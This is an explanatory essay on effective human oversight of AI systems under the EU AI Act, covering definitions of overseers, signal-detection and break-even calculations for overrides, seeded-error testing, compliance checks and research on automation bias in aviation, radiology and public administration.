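*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes two roles that people often confuse. Someone is part of the decision process (usually called a "human in the loop") if the process cannot produce a result without her. Someone has a corrective role (a "human on the loop") if the process produces results by default but she can prevent or change them. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who holds the corrective role and is systematically prepared to monitor the system and intervene, so that she substantially reduces its risks. An official who approves every result without reading it does not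 meet this definition, even if the process requires her approval.

The distinction helps to compare two EU laws. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", so on its wording the test is whether a person took part. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can oversee the system effectively. A hospital where software assigns beds by itself, but a well-prepared nurse watches and can reverse an assignment, may protect patients better than one where a clerk confirms every assignment.

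Baum and Laux conclude that oversight is always corrective. This view is stricter than the Act, which counts confirmation of a biometric match by two people as an oversight measure, but they do not claim to interpret the Act's terms. They accept that one person can both help to run a process and oversee it, but warn that such a person may lack the distance to judge it.

### Three levels of effectiveness

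The European Data Protection Supervisor, in guidance on automated decisions (EDPS, 2025), calls oversight effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds to the usual elements of monitoring and intervening that oversight is deliberate, concerns a specific task and aims to mitigate risks sufficiently. Under its definition, overseers intervene when their professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it, and oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of the resulting harms.

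Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. They are easiest to see in the emergency department:

- Handover: the software crashes or reports that it cannot rank a patient, and the nurse takes over.
- Error detection: the software ranks a man with chest pain ninth without any sign of trouble, and she has to notice and decide whether to override it.
- Synergy: she overrides the wrong rankings and leaves the right ones alone, to the point where she and the software together do better than either would alone.

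A nurse can be good at the first level and poor at the second, because a crash is obvious but a wrong ranking looks like any other. Meeting the second level also doesn't guarantee that oversight is effective under the definition. If she catches some wrong rankings but changes even more right ones to wrong, she is detecting errors while total harm may be rising.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

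Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. In each of the following examples, the overseer fails to meet only one of them. Three of the examples involve a recruiter who oversees software that rejects job applicants.

- Causal power is the power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The recruiter sees that a rejection is wrong and clicks "withhold", but nobody has connected the button to the mail server and the rejection goes out. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option.
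- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what to do and when. The button now works, and the recruiter is alert and willing, but her screen shows only "41 out of 100". She cannot see that the software gave no credit for a foreign degree.
- Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it out. The operator of a self-driving test car sees a pedestrian, knows that braking would prevent a crash and wants to brake. The brakes work, but she freezes in panic.
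- Fitting intentions are intentions that suit the role. The recruiter has the file and a working button, is wide awake and knows the rejection is wrong. She lets it stand because she does not want a colleague with young children.

On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions. The recruiter who let the rejection stand is responsible for it, but the one whose button did not work is not, regardless of her job title. Several parties can be responsible at once, including the employer that installed the button.

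Real cases can be hard to classify. The operator's inattention in the Tempe crash could be a failure of self-control or of intentions. Sterz and colleagues note the same ambiguity in "learned carelessness", which is closely related to the complacency that investigators described after that crash. The diagnosis matters because shorter shifts might help with a failure of self-control but do little about a failure of intentions.

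Losing one condition may also weaken another. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. Feeling less knowledgeable doesn't mean they knew less, but an overseer who believes she cannot change anything has little reason to study the case.

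The AI Act covers the four conditions unevenly. Article 26(2) requires overseers to have authority, which is part of causal power, and training and competence, which mainly serve epistemic access. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 addresses the overseer's intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that designers cannot guarantee good intentions, but suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes them more likely.

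The conditions are more useful for finding out why oversight fails than for deciding whether it works, because Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave open how much is enough in a given context. Measuring how well an overseer does requires comparing her decisions with the right answers.

### Sensitivity and threshold

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory, which psychologists use for any judgement based on imperfect evidence, to the overseer's task. The signals are the system's wrong outputs. Two rates describe the overseer's performance. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs she overrides, and the false override rate is the share of right outputs she overrides.

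An overseer feels some degree of suspicion about every output. Wrong outputs make her more suspicious on average, but some right outputs look odd and some wrong ones look fine. She overrides an output when her suspicion exceeds a threshold. Langer and colleagues therefore distinguish between her sensitivity, which is how well her suspicion separates wrong outputs from right ones, and her response bias, which is where she sets the threshold. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science warns that simple accuracy measures often mix the two.

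If suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread in both groups, sensitivity is

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false override rate),

where z turns a share into the corresponding position on the standard normal curve. An overseer who overrides 40% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones has a sensitivity of −0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.4.

Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, of which the system gets 50 wrong. She corrects 20 of the 50 errors (40%), leaving 30. She also overrides 5% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 47 or 48 new errors. The total rises from 50 to about 78.

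She could raise her threshold and override only when she is surer. The table shows the results for the same 1,000 cases, and its last row is for an overseer with much higher sensitivity.

| Sensitivity | False override rate | Detection rate | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Errors in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 15% | 64% | 32 | 143 | 161 |
| 1.4 | 5% | 40% | 20 | 48 | 78 |
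| 1.4 | 1% | 17% | 9 | 10 | 51 |
| 1.4 | 0.25% | 8% | 4 | 2 | 48 |
| 3.0 | 1% | 75% | 38 | 10 | 22 |

The fourth row is close to the best this overseer can do with any threshold. There she overrides about six outputs in 1,000 and removes a net one or two errors. Telling her to be more critical would only lower her threshold and increase the total number of errors. To remove many errors she needs higher sensitivity, which requires better information about each case or more skill in judging it.

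Some errors are hard to detect in a single case. If software ranks women slightly too low, each ranking can look reasonable, and the pattern appears only across hundreds of them. Gaube and colleagues therefore add a layer of people who review aggregate data over days or weeks and can have the system retrained.

### The break-even rule

Let e be the system's error rate, d the detection rate and f the false override rate. Out of N yes-or-no decisions, the overseer corrects N·d·e errors and adds N·f·(1 − e). She lowers the number of errors only if

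d · e > f · (1 − e).

With e = 5% and d = 40%, the left side is 0.02, so the false override rate must stay below 0.02/0.95, or about 2.1%. The overseer in the example has a rate of 5%, more than twice the limit.

The rule gets harder to satisfy as systems improve. At the same detection rate, the limit is 10% for a system that errs in 20% of cases and 0.4% for one that errs in 1%. An overseer who helped with last year's software may therefore do harm with this year's, even if they review cases in the same way.

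The simple rule counts every error as equally bad, but some errors do more harm than others. If the software ranks a critically ill patient low, he may die, while a nurse who wrongly moves a healthy patient up makes other people wait longer. If a wrong output that gets through does ten times as much harm as a wrong override, the limit rises from 2.1% to about 21%, and the overseer who raised the number of errors from 50 to 78 does more good than harm. Whoever applies the rule has to choose how much weight to give each kind of error, and people will disagree about that choice.

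The simple rule is too generous when there are more than two possible outputs. Overriding a wrong yes-or-no output always produces the right one, but an overseer who rejects a wrong treatment from a list of ten may pick another wrong one. If she picks the right one only half the time, the limit falls to about 1%.

One solution is to show the overseer fewer cases. Sterz and colleagues list preselecting outputs for review among the design features that can help her. They describe a method in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. If the set has only one answer, the system decides alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, this restriction made the joint decisions more accurate.

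The break-even rule explains why preselection can work. Suppose the software flags 100 of its 1,000 decisions as doubtful, and these include 30 of the 50 errors. The same overseer, with the same two rates, now corrects 12 errors and adds three or four. The total falls from 50 to about 42, whereas reviewing every decision raised it to 78. This assumes that she judges doubtful cases as well as ordinary ones, which is optimistic. The other 20 errors also go uncorrected, because the software did not flag them as doubtful.

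### What an override rate can't show

Organisations usually know how often their overseers override the system, because the software logs it, but overseers with the same override rate can leave very different numbers of errors. Suppose the log shows 68 overrides in 1,000 cases and the system was wrong in 50. One overseer may have caught all 50 errors and made 18 correct outputs wrong, which leaves 18 errors. The overseer in the example caught 20 and made 48 correct outputs wrong, which leaves 78. A third may have picked 68 cases at random, in which case she probably caught three or four errors and left about 111.

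A low override rate is just as ambiguous. If an overseer overrides five of 1,000 outputs, the system may have made only five errors and the overseer caught them all, or it may have made 50 and the overseer missed at least 45. Nobody can tell a good system from an inattentive overseer without knowing which outputs were wrong. The override rates that public agencies report have the same problem.

In many high-risk uses, no one ever learns the right answer. An employer, for example, does not find out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. One solution is to mix in cases whose answers the organisation already knows.

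### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known wrong output that testers place among real cases to see whether the overseer notices. Airports have the most experience with this. Their X-ray machines run threat image projection, which adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she suspects something, and the machine immediately displays whether the threat was fictitious. If it was, she inspects the bag again without the added image. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussing it in 1964 for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

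The practice is used to measure the screener's detection rate and to make threats less rare for her. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and real bombs almost never appear.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) tested whether the measurement is sound, using about 1.2 million fictitious threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Each score depends partly on luck because some images are much easier than others. The researchers therefore estimated reliability, the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in ability. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took about 100 fictitious threats per screener, provided that screeners missed more than a tenth of the images on average.

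A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication. For decisions with consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues cite recommendations of at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. According to the formula they used, which fitted their data, reaching 0.8 would take roughly 170 fictitious threats and reaching 0.9 would take roughly 390. The airport added a fictitious threat to 2.9% of bags, so each screener had to check about 3,400 bags to encounter 100 of them.

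Buser and colleagues also compared screeners' scores on fictitious threats with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with better scores were more likely to find the real items. This is the most important result for anyone who wants to use seeded errors elsewhere, because seeded errors are useful only if performance on them predicts performance on real ones. However, the result comes from one airport, and in earlier research that they describe, one data set showed a correlation of 0.31 and another showed none.

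The seeded errors have to resemble real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had screeners rate how realistic a sample of X-ray images with inserted threats looked. Buser and colleagues report that about a third looked unrealistic. A screener who spots an odd edge around a gun is detecting a trace of the software that inserted it. Monichetti and Snyder (2000), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*, written for the US aviation authority, proposed checking realism directly by comparing screeners' hits, misses and false alarms on real and fictitious threats. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommended a large library of items representative of what screeners have to find.

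A laboratory study shows how narrow the benefit can be. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the displays contained a T. Half of the students also did a version that mixed 50 extra displays, each with a known T and followed by feedback, into 250 ordinary ones. They found more of the rare Ts in the ordinary displays, without more false alarms. In a second experiment, the target could be a T or an O, and the extra displays helped mainly with whichever letter they showed more often. Later experiments suggested that the extra displays worked by making that target seem more common and guiding attention towards its features.

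If this holds for overseers of AI systems, a hospital that seeds only misranked heart patients should not expect its nurses to get better at noticing misranked children. A detection rate recorded while seeded errors are frequent also probably overstates the share of errors nurses would catch once the hospital stops seeding.

Seeding works at airports partly because a fictitious gun harms nobody. Deliberately ranking a real patient wrongly could harm that patient, so the Spanish guide on human oversight confines deliberate errors to test environments. An invented patient or job applicant is safer, as long as the software withdraws the case before anyone assigns it a bed or an interview. The employer should also insert outputs known to be correct, because the break-even rule needs a false override rate as well as a detection rate. The airport system measures only the detection rate, since it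 records only hits and misses on the threats it adds.

### How many seeded errors a test needs

Suppose a hospital wants to show that a nurse detects more than 80% of errors. The usual standard of 95% confidence requires that, if her detection rate were exactly 80%, the probability of a result at least as good as hers would be below 5%. At that rate, she would catch 13 seeded errors out of 13 with probability 0.8¹³, or 5.5%, and 14 out of 14 with probability 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%. The test therefore needs at least 14 seeded errors, and with 14 she must catch them all. If she misses one, she needs 21 out of 22, and if she misses two, 28 out of 30.

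Small tests fail many good overseers. A nurse who catches 90% of errors has a 23% chance of catching 14 in a row and a 41% chance of catching at least 28 out of 30. A hospital that uses the 14-error test will therefore fail most nurses this good. If it lets them retake the test until they pass, a pass no longer gives 95% confidence.

Testing the false override rate takes more cases because the limits are so low. To show that her rate is below 2.1%, the nurse would have to review about 140 correct outputs and override none of them. All these figures assume that the cases are independent and about as difficult as real ones, so a test of 14 glaring errors would show only that she catches glaring errors.

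### Testing compliance with Article 14

An authority could check oversight with a checklist or an experiment. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes these as two ends of a range. A checklist turns the legal requirements into items an auditor can tick, such as whether there is a stop button or whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias. In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set time while testers record whether they notice wrong outputs and override them correctly. Testers can also compare designs, such as different ways of explaining an output.

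A small company can complete a checklist cheaply, without hiring a psychologist. But a checklist records only that the means of oversight exist, and people may not use them. Uber's car in Tempe had an operator in the driver's seat who could brake at any time, so it would have passed on both points.

Experiments measure whether oversight is effective, but they need specialists in research with human participants, and their results may not carry over from one hospital to another. It is also unclear how often a company would have to repeat them, since a software update or a change of staff could alter the results.

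So far, proposals for checking compliance tend to favour checks that are easier to carry out. Buscemi and colleagues divide their checks under the AI Act into controls, which look at processes and safeguards, and tests, which measure behaviour. All seven of their checks on human oversight are controls, while five of the seven on technical robustness are tests. An auditor who followed this scheme would stress-test the software but would not measure how well the overseer performs.

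Gaube and colleagues offer a template in which an organisation writes down who monitors what, which signals they receive and how they can intervene. They tried it in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Using the template in the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. An ordinary checklist could easily have missed this, because having two overseers looks better than having one. The template describes how oversight is arranged but doesn't measure how well anyone performs it.

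Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest using the checklist first and running an experiment if the result is unclear. This would miss the cases that most need an experiment, since an office where everyone approves everything can still get a clear result on the checklist. It would probably be better to base the choice on how severe the possible harm is. Seeded errors could offset much of the extra cost of experiments, because the deployer can run them during normal work with its own staff. The provider can't do that for every customer, but it could test its interface on a sample of typical overseers before sale and pass on the results.

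Any test also needs a pass mark, and there is no agreement on what it should be. Baum and Laux point out that there is no ground truth for "safe enough". Langer, Lazar and Baum add that, without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if a company justifies it after the fact. For some requirements, the right answers are also disputed. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once, so testers may not agree on which outputs to seed as unfair.

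Regulators can still set a numerical threshold, as they do in aviation security, where EU rules prescribe extra training for screeners whose detection of fictitious threats falls below a set level. For AI systems, the break-even rule could provide a minimum, with weights for the different harms. An overseer who adds more harm than she removes does the opposite of what Article 14(2) requires. A provider or deployer would have to fix the weights and the required rates before the test, since afterwards it could choose them to fit its overseers' results.

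## Why people accept wrong outputs

A low detection rate shows that an overseer lets wrong outputs through, but not why. If the emergency department's software ranks a man with chest pain ninth and the nurse leaves him there, she may have trusted the list too much or been too busy to look at it. She may also have reasonably relied on software that is usually right, or agreed with the ranking out of prejudice. These explanations call for different remedies.

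### Automation bias and its neighbours

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output more than its accuracy warrants. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes two kinds of mistake it leads to. A person makes an error of commission when she follows a wrong output without checking it, or despite better information that contradicts it. She makes an error of omission when she fails to act because the system gave no alert. The nurse makes the first kind if she leaves the man in ninth place because the list puts him there, and the second if, because no alarm has sounded, she overlooks a patient whose breathing is getting worse.

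Complacency means monitoring too little. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, it arises when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it. Researchers disagree about whether complacency and automation bias are separate, and Romeo and Conti use the terms interchangeably, but the distinction is still useful to a hospital. Taking other tasks away from the nurse gives her time to read the man's file, but it may not help if she reads it and concludes that the software must be right.

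Accepting a wrong output can also be reasonable. Suppose a nurse uses software to help answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient needs a doctor within ten minutes. The software is right 95% of the time and the nurse alone is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, either the software is right and she is wrong (0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19) or the reverse (0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04), so the software is right in 0.19/0.23, or about 83%, of their disagreements. If nothing else distinguishes these cases, she does best to follow it every time, even though she will then give up a correct judgement in about 17% of them. The calculation is different if she can see something that isn't in the software's data, such as that the patient is grey and sweating.

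Selective adherence means following advice that fits one's prejudice and rejecting advice that does not. A nurse who believes that one group of patients exaggerates pain might accept every low ranking for them and correct low rankings for everyone else. Her override rate would look healthy, and she would probably pass a test for automation bias. The hospital would notice only if it compared her overrides across groups of patients.

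### What would show that reliance is excessive

Even sensible people accept some wrong outputs, so counting how often this happens is not enough. The experimenter also has to know what participants would have done without the system, because the advice did not mislead anyone who would have got the case wrong anyway.

Jessica Hullman and colleagues also object that in many experiments, even an ideally rational participant could not have worked out the right answer from the information provided (reported in Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*). If a loan officer sees a wrong score and three facts about the applicant that support it, following the score is not a bias. A convincing experiment therefore has to give participants information that reveals the error, and tell them (or let them learn) how far to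 trust each source.

### Students and pilots in a simulator

An early experiment came close to meeting these conditions. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students fly a simple simulator, half with an automated aid and half with instruments only. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. The students had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and press buttons when a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a point on the map. The aid correctly announced most of the 100 such events, but it gave no alert for six and a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers told the aided students that the aid could fail and that the instruments never did.

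Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reported that students with a computer aid missed 41% of the six events that the aid did not flag, while students without the aid missed 3%. The aided students also followed about 65% of the aid's wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions.

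The students relied too much on the aid in those twelve events, but it still helped overall. Students with the aid handled 88.7 of the 100 events correctly, and those without it handled 83.7. The aided students got about 11 more events right where the aid was correct and about 6 fewer where it was silent or wrong. The aid therefore did more good than harm unless each mistake it caused was at least 1.8 times as bad as each mistake it prevented. That could easily be the case in a cockpit, where missing an engine fire is worse than making a radio call late.

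The students underestimated the aid's reliability. It announced 94% of events, but on average they guessed 81%. They knew that it failed and still let it decide. Students who felt that the aid took over responsibility for the task made more mistakes. This fits one explanation in Aviation Today's account, that people put in less effort when they share a task, even with a machine.

A second experiment in Skitka's report tested several remedies on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Having a second person made no difference to either kind of mistake, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid. This suggests that a second reviewer or an on-screen reminder may not be enough to fix oversight, although the second person in the experiment also had multiplication problems to solve.

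Professionals made the same mistakes. In a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, pilots received a false message that an engine was on fire. The researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. According to Aviation Today, virtually all of them shut down an engine, then said in a questionnaire that the message alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire.

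### Radiologists and mammograms

Recent experiments have often used mammograms because later tests can establish who had cancer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

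| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. Dratsch and colleagues compared ratings under right and wrong suggestions but had no readings without a suggestion, so the 12 images with wrong suggestions might just have been harder. They would have had to be much harder to explain a drop of 60 percentage points, so the suggestions probably caused most of it.

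*Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues (*Radiology*, July 2026), tracked the eyes of ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms, of which 14 were false negatives and 14 false positives (Hall 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). When the AI system missed a cancer, readers found a median of 39% of the cancers, compared with 71% when they read without AI (AuntMinnie, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*). They also looked at these images less often and for less time. The wrong advice itself reduced monitoring, which makes the distinction between automation bias and complacency less clear. The sample was small, but the fall was large and the comparison was fair.

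Experience seems to have protected people better in the newest experiment. Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 invented cases, each with an estimated risk of cancer that was either sensible or badly wrong. Junior trainees chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases with a sensible estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. Senior trainees did almost as well with wrong estimates (89.3%) as with sensible ones (90.7%). They lost nearly all confidence in the estimate when it was wrong, while the juniors still trusted it moderately.

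These senior trainees withstood wrong advice better than Dratsch and colleagues' most experienced radiologists, which may be because the errors were easier to see. Atman and colleagues described each case in words, so nobody had to find anything in an image, and the wrong estimates differed from the sensible ones by 33 to 80 percentage points. Someone who knew the guidelines could see at once that a 10% risk did not fit the description of a malignant mass. Experience probably protects people more when the error shows in information they can interpret than when they have to search for it.

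### Officials and discriminatory advice

Most high-risk uses in Annex III concern decisions about people, where prejudice matters more than it does with mammograms. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested for automation bias and selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with more than a thousand civil servants. In all three, participants deferred no more to an algorithm's prediction than to the same prediction from a human expert. In the second, participants followed advice more readily if it matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal, in which the Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases, had made the civil servants more alert.

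Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias by asking whether people trust algorithms more than they trust human experts, and found that they do not. Someone who follows both too readily will still accept the algorithm's wrong outputs, so this finding does not contradict the experiments with pilots and radiologists, which tested whether people follow a system against better evidence.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment closer to the overseer's task in the AI Act. Professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a discriminatory system. They followed the discriminatory recommendations about as readily as the fair ones, so having a person decide did not prevent the discrimination. One likely reason is that discrimination, unlike a missed tumour, is rarely visible in a single case.

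### Why the results conflict

According to the blog Ethical Psychology (2026), Goddard and colleagues (2012) reviewed 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and human-computer interaction research and found automation bias to be a robust effect. Romeo and Conti report that Goddard and colleagues found the bias to be stronger under heavy workloads, time pressure and complex tasks, and weaker when people are confident in their own judgement. Lyell and Coiera added in a 2017 review that people trust a system more when its output is hard to verify. This is awkward for the AI Act because organisations tend to buy AI systems for judgements that are laborious to check.

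Romeo and Conti's own review covers 35 experiments published between 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants. It adds knowledge of AI, professional expertise and the effort needed to check outputs to the list of influences. It gives no single figure for the strength of the bias, and such a figure would not mean much because the tasks differ so much.

Berger and colleagues summarise an analysis of 74 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which found that people and AI systems working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination did better where the person was stronger and worse where the AI system was. The worse results follow from how often the stronger system is right when the two disagree. If it is right in 83% of disagreements, a person who can't tell when it is wrong will usually make things worse by overriding it. A combination can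 do worse than the better of the two and still beat the person alone, as the aided students in the simulator did.

People also reject correct outputs. In a randomised trial that Sánchez (2026) describes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, physicians with access to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and physicians without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If anything, the physicians with access relied on it too little. Psychologists call a general reluctance to follow algorithms "algorithm aversion", and the same person may show it in one task and automation bias in another.

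The sharpest conflict in the evidence is between experiments that give people wrong suggestions and trials in clinical practice, where AI improved detection. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomised about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. Their reading workload fell by 44%, and cancers found between screenings were no more common. In a colonoscopy trial that Sánchez also describes, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* points out that a week after the eye-tracking study, the same journal published another in which AI brought general radiologists closer to specialists at detecting cancer.

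Both sets of results can be true. Suppose an AI system flags the cancer in 850 of 1,000 women with breast cancer and misses it in the other 150. If the readers' detection rate among those 150 falls by 32 percentage points, as in the eye-tracking study, they miss 48 more cancers. The system makes up for this if it raises their detection rate among the 850 by about 6 percentage points. A trial measures the balance of these gains and losses, while an experiment that fills its test set with wrong suggestions measures mainly the losses. The trial is therefore better evidence for deciding whether to use the system at all. The experiment is more useful for judging whether radiologists work as a safeguard against the system's mistakes, which is what the AI Act asks of overseers.

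The AI in these experiments was also wrong far more often than a good system would be. Its suggestion was wrong for 30% of the test mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' study, for nearly half in the eye-tracking study and for half of the cases Atman and colleagues used. This could distort the results in either direction. People would soon stop following a system once they learned it was wrong half the time, so the experiments may exaggerate how long they would go on being misled. But someone who has watched a system get 500 cases right in a row may trust it more than any participant in a one-day experiment.

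Nobody's health depended on the answers in these experiments either, so participants may have taken less care than they would with real patients. But they knew they were being studied, which tends to make people more careful.

### Rare errors

People miss more targets when targets are rare, as in airport screening, partly because they stop searching sooner when longer searches have rarely found anything. They also demand stronger evidence before reporting a target. This is reasonable to some extent, but it creates a problem for anyone who oversees an accurate system, because the errors they need to catch are rare.

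Say that a wrong output does w times as much harm as a mistaken override, and that the system's error rate is e. An overseer who wants to minimise total harm should override an output only if what she sees is at least

(1 − e) / (e · w)

times as probable for a wrong output as for a right one. With w = 10, the factor is 1.9 for a system that errs in 5% of cases and 9.9 for one that errs in 1%. The table gives the results for the overseer with a sensitivity of 1.4, whose errors the break-even rule was applied to earlier, if she sets her threshold perfectly each time.

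| System's error rate | False override rate | Detection rate | Wrong outputs that get through, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48% | 91% | about 1,760 |
| 5% | 12% | 60% | about 2,020 |
| 1% | 1% | 17% | about 830 |
| 0.1% | 0.003% | 0.5% | about 100 |

Her detection rate collapses because she has less reason to believe that an odd-looking output is wrong, even though she is just as attentive and skilled in the last row as in the first. When the error rate improves from 20% to 5%, slightly more wrong outputs get through than before, because her overrides fall faster than the system's mistakes. Total harm still goes down, since she wrongly overrides far fewer correct outputs. At an error rate of one in a thousand, she is close to useless as a safeguard.

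This model is idealised, because real overseers do not know the exact error rate and may shift their threshold too much or too little. But it shows that a low detection rate on rare errors does not prove automation bias.

Preselecting the cases an overseer reviews helps only if errors are much more common among them. The vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe made this point about screening in an editorial quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025). About 0.4% of women screened in North America have cancer. If an AI system safely removed half the mammograms, the share among the rest would rise only to 0.8%, so cancer would still be rare.

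Cancers are rarer among mammograms that an AI system has marked as clear than among mammograms in general. If the system catches 85% of cancers and marks 95% of all mammograms as clear, then about one cleared image in 1,600 contains a cancer, compared with one in 250 of all mammograms. A reader who spends less time on cleared images, as those in the eye-tracking study did, is responding to a real difference in risk. But a hospital then can't count on her to catch the cancers that the system missed.

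### Do explanations help?

A common proposal is to have the system explain its outputs so that the overseer can see where it went wrong. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists and 20 difficult cases. One group worked alone. The other three each received a different form of advice from GPT-4: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

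Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The gains were 5 points with the single diagnosis and 2.5 with the list, and neither was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's mistakes.

Their figures support this only in part. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning adopted the wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases. Those who saw the diagnosis with only a brief text did so in 25.0% to 30.6%, depending on whether the text was correct. So the reasoning doesn't seem to have helped radiologists reject wrong diagnoses. Those who saw it did follow somewhat more of the right ones, and GPT-4 itself was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75%). In cases where GPT-4 was right in every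 format or wrong in every format, the reasoning made no significant difference. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 was wrong in only four of the 20 cases, so none of these comparisons is very firm.

Radiologists did worst with the ranked list, adopting a wrong first diagnosis from it in 63.3% to 80.0% of cases, more than twice as often as with a bare diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so readers stop thinking of others. A designer might well have expected the list to reduce such errors, since it shows that the system is unsure.

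GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups. The radiologists would have scored higher overall if they had followed it more. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and stronger models have since replaced it, so this gap has probably widened.

Highlighting parts of an image is another form of explanation. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, first unaided, then with AI advice, then with advice and a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category. According to the headline, AI can mislead radiologists and "make the error more persuasive". Six readers are too few to settle the matter, but the effect is plausible. A heatmap shows which tissue influenced the advice without giving any reason to think the advice is correct.

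In their review, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations did not help people working with AI outperform the better of the person or the AI alone. Romeo and Conti conclude in theirs that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Very technical or very simple explanations can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Putting more effort into verifying the output did reduce misplaced trust.

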